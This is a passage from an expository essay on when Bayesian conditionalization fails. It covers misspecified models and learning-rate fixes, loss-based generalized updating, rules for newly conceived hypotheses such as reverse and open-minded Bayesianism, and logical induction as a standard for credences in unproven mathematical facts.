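If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior may not settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a learner who considers only two chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, for a coin that is actually fair. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favors 0.8 by about a million to one, and with 45 heads it favors 0.2 equally strongly. The number of heads will differ from 50 by at least five more than a third of the time, so the learner will often be extremely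 confident that one hypothesis is better even though both are equally far from the truth.

None of this contradicts the theorems in earlier sections. The expected-accuracy theorem averages over the possibilities in your prior, which in the first example don't include a fair coin. If you start with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the two hypotheses, your prior gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses a probability of about 1 in 130,000. You expect either about 20 heads or about 70. In either case, conditionalizing soon identifies the right chance, after which your average Brier score will be 0.16 or 0.21, while fixed weights would leave it at 0.25. Because conditionalizing does better in these cases, fixed weights don't dominate it. The theorems show that conditionalizing is the best way to use your prior, but this prior is a bad guide to this coin.

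The obvious fix is to consider more hypotheses. A learner who considers every chance between 0.2 and 0.7 will converge on 0.5. But in more complicated problems, there may be no practical way to add all the missing hypotheses.

### Bayesian regression with a wrong assumption about noise

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested Bayesian updating in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. The task was to predict a quantity Y from up to 50 variables. Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus random noise. The Bayesian learner compared models that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two and so on, and averaged their predictions, weighting each by its model's posterior probability.

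In the control experiment, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, as the learner's models assumed. In the other experiment, a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. If the coin landed heads, Y and all the other variables were exactly zero. If it landed tails, the data were generated as before but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance was still 1/40. The models were now wrong about the noise, although one of them still contained the correct formula for predicting Y. The points at zero lay exactly where that formula predicts, so they look harmless.

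The learner did very well in the control experiment. In the other experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen report that its squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 data points. It favored models with far too many variables and was overconfident about its predictions. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the researchers allowed 100 variables instead of 50. They suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many. They haven't proved this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

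Each false model assumes constant noise, but a mixture of many of them can have little noise near zero and more elsewhere, as the real data did. The mixture therefore had an excellent logarithmic score, better than that of any single model, even though most of the models in it were poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". The mixture still predicted Y badly, because the link between a good logarithmic score and a small squared error holds for each single model but not for mixtures. By about the 90th data point in one run, the mixture led the best single model by a margin that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own prior. This strongly suggests that something is wrong with the models, but conditionalizing gives the learner no way to act on it.

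Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new credence in a hypothesis ∝ old credence × (probability it gave the data)^η

If η is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization, and if η is 0, beliefs never change. They prove that, in settings like theirs, a small enough η makes the result formally identical to an ordinary posterior in a different set of models that does contain the truth. The usual convergence results then apply, but learning is slower.

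The right η depends on the unknown truth, so they choose it by trial. For each of a range of values from 1 down to 1/256, their method goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the earlier ones. It scores the average penalty of the individual models, weighted by the current posterior, rather than the penalty of their mixture. A value of η therefore can't score well only because the mixture happens to predict well. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η don't work, because they score the mixture and so favor values close to 1.

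With this method, the learner did far better when the assumption about noise was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. In a related experiment, the method beat standard updating even when the models were correct, because the real effects were much smaller than the prior implied. The researchers admit that they chose especially difficult data, but the problem persisted on a smaller scale when the points were near zero instead of exactly at zero. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide in which the method clearly beat standard updating on several real data sets.

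The remedy only helps the posterior find the best single hypothesis on the list, which ordinary updating already does with the coin that you think has a chance of 0.2 or 0.7. A learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the shift in the odds after 100 tosses from a factor of 800,000 to a factor of about 4, but with more tosses you would still become certain of 0.7. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their supplementary material that their method doesn't solve some problems with false models.

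### Updating with a loss function

If every hypothesis you consider is false, it is unclear what a credence in one of them could mean. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, answer by changing the question. Instead of asking which hypothesis is true, you ask which value of some quantity would give the lowest average loss if you knew the whole population. For example, the median is the value with the smallest average distance from the data. You can have credences about the median without any theory of how the data arise. Their rule is

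new credence in a value ∝ old credence × exp(−loss of that value on the data)

If the loss is the logarithmic penalty, this rule is conditionalization. With other losses it is not, but it has a coherence argument of its own. The argument starts from the requirement that updating on two observations in turn should give the same result as updating on both together. It then treats the choice of a posterior as a decision that balances keeping the expected loss on the data low against staying close to the prior. The proof shows that, given this requirement, distance from the prior must be measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the rule follows.

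The requirement leaves the scale of the loss open. Suppose you give equal credence to median waiting times of 10, 20 and 30 minutes at a clinic, and then observe waits of 18 and 24 minutes. The total distances from the three medians to the observed waits are 22, 6 and 18 minutes, so the rule raises your credence in a median of 20 minutes above 0.99999. If you measure the same times in hours, that credence rises only to 0.39. Ordinary conditionalization avoids this problem because probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the logarithmic penalty. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to set the scale in other cases. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that people who update this way should be willing to bet on the result, so the weight of the data relative to the prior has to be meaningful.

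*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between posteriors that represent beliefs and posteriors that are decisions. On this view, the scale of the loss is part of the decision problem, and no fact about probability determines it.

The difference matters for Lewis's betting argument. Suppose you have credence 0.4 that a coin's chance of heads is 0.2 and credence 0.6 that it is 0.7, and you use a learning rate of 0.5. After one toss lands heads, conditionalizing would raise your credence in the 0.7 chance to 0.84, but the weakened rule raises it only to 0.74. If these numbers are your betting prices, a bookie can guarantee you a loss of about 5 cents on a $1 ticket. If they are only weights for making predictions, you have no reason to bet at those prices. Someone with no credences about the data also has no conditional credences to violate. Generalized updating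 therefore avoids the betting argument only to the extent that its results aren't ordinary credences.

You could also choose the mixture weights that would have predicted the data best. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, these are 0.4 on the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.2 and 0.6 on the hypothesis that it is 0.7, which gives the correct prediction of 0.5. These weights don't concentrate on a single hypothesis as evidence accumulates. They measure how useful each hypothesis is for prediction when combined with the other, so a hypothesis can have a weight of 0.6 and still be certainly false.

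### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

Lewis's ideal agent has already thought of every hypothesis, but real people sometimes think of new ones. Conditionalization doesn't determine how much credence they should give a new hypothesis, because they had no prior credence in it. The betting argument doesn't determine this either, because a bookie who knows no more than they do can't offer bets on a hypothesis before anyone has thought of it.

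In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for this situation. When you become aware of a new possibility, you give it some credence and keep the ratios between your credences in the old possibilities. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient's nausea is due either to a virus (0.6) or to food poisoning (0.4), and a colleague mentions that it could be a side effect of a drug. If the doctor gives the drug explanation a credence of 0.2, the other two credences shrink to 0.48 and 0.32. The rule gets its name because conditionalizing the new credences on the old possibilities gives back the credences the doctor started with.

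Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This should make you less confident of an affair relative to the possibility that they are only friends, because what you saw now has an innocent explanation.

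Mahtani raises a different problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also think it is equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. You can't keep both ratios unless you give the new possibility a credence of zero. The rule therefore needs a way to determine which old beliefs to preserve, and its formal statement doesn't include one. The rule is reasonable in the doctor's case only because the drug seems to have no bearing on how likely a virus is relative to food poisoning.

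### Open-minded Bayesianism

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a version of Bayesianism that allows for new hypotheses from the start. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe several variants. In one, you reserve some credence for a "catch-all", the claim that none of your current hypotheses is true, and take the prior for each new hypothesis out of that reserve. A catch-all is hard to calculate with because nobody knows what probability it gives to the data. In another variant, you ignore the catch-all and treat all your credences as conditional on one of your current hypotheses being true. When a new hypothesis arrives, you give it whatever posterior you like and shrink the others in proportion. A hybrid variant uses these conditional credences most of the time but uses the catch-all when a new hypothesis arrives.

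Sterkenburg and de Heide show that all these variants can lose the guarantee of convergence, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and your list already includes this hypothesis. People keep proposing new hypotheses that say the next toss is certain to land tails, and you give each one a credence of 0.2 when it is proposed. Even if you have otherwise learned the true chance, each proposal raises your credence in tails from about 0.1 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The next head refutes the new hypothesis, but someone soon proposes another, which raises your credence in tails again.

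Requiring you to choose a prior for each new hypothesis and then update on the old data can make things worse, because people can tailor a new hypothesis to fit every past toss. After ten tosses with nine heads, the true hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of about 0.04. A tailored hypothesis gives it a probability of 1, so a prior of 1/200 is enough to give the tailored hypothesis a posterior above 1/10. For longer sequences, an even smaller prior is enough.

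If only finitely many new hypotheses arrive, convergence still holds, because after the last one you are an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list. For the general case, Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a "forward-looking" version. New hypotheses take their priors from a limited reserve, and each is treated as having predicted the past data exactly as well as you did. Tailoring a hypothesis to old data then gives it no advantage, and convergence is restored.

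This protection can also exclude evidence that seems legitimate. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and most people regard that success as strong evidence for the theory. Under the forward-looking rule, the theory gets no credit for it unless the credit is already built into the prior. Someone who thinks old evidence can support a new theory has to judge whether the theory was made to fit that evidence, which no updating rule determines.

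### Logical facts not yet worked out

A similar problem arises when someone has all the evidence they need but hasn't worked out what follows from it. The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth and, as usually applied, in every mathematical truth too. Maher gives the example of someone who has no idea what the square root of 289 is. By that standard the person is incoherent, because they should already be certain that it is 17. Conditionalization can't describe what they learn by working it out, because an ideal agent would have known the answer from the start.

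In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a more realistic standard, in which something is possible for you unless you know it is false. Before you calculate the square root of 289, you can divide your credence among 15, 16, 17 and 18. Finding the answer then eliminates the others, much as an observation would. This explains how you can learn by calculating, but it allows almost any credences beforehand, including foolish ones. For example, if you know that even numbers have even squares but haven't connected this with the fact that 289 is odd, the standard doesn't require you to rule out 16 and 18.

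In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard stricter than Hacking's but weaker than the probability axioms. Their theory of logical induction treats credences as market prices. Each day, the market prices tickets that pay $1 if some mathematical statement is true, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders are computer programs that must decide what to buy and sell within a reasonable time. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that no such trader exploits. The algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can't make a significant profit.

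Ordinary Dutch book arguments assume a bookie with unlimited logical ability, who can exploit anyone who hasn't yet worked out a theorem. Limiting traders to feasible calculations lets a computable reasoner meet the standard. For example, if no quick method predicts the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents for digits far along the sequence, long before anyone calculates them. In the limit, the prices also obey the probability axioms.

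The guarantees concern the long run, though. On any particular day the prices can be incoherent, and traders can make limited profits along the way. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It recalculates all its prices in response to the traders rather than conditionalizing on each new theorem, so conditionalization is no longer the basic rule of learning.

The same standard applies to the fair coin that you think must have a 0.2 or a 0.7 chance of landing heads. After a few dozen tosses, you will price a ticket that pays $1 on heads at about 70 cents. Someone who sells you a ticket at that price before every toss will make about $20 per hundred tosses, as long as half the tosses land heads. Lewis's bookie can't guarantee this profit, because the coin could start landing heads more often, so your updating meets Lewis's standard. A learner who met Garrabrant's standard would have to stop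 paying 70 cents, even if they had never considered that the coin might be fair.
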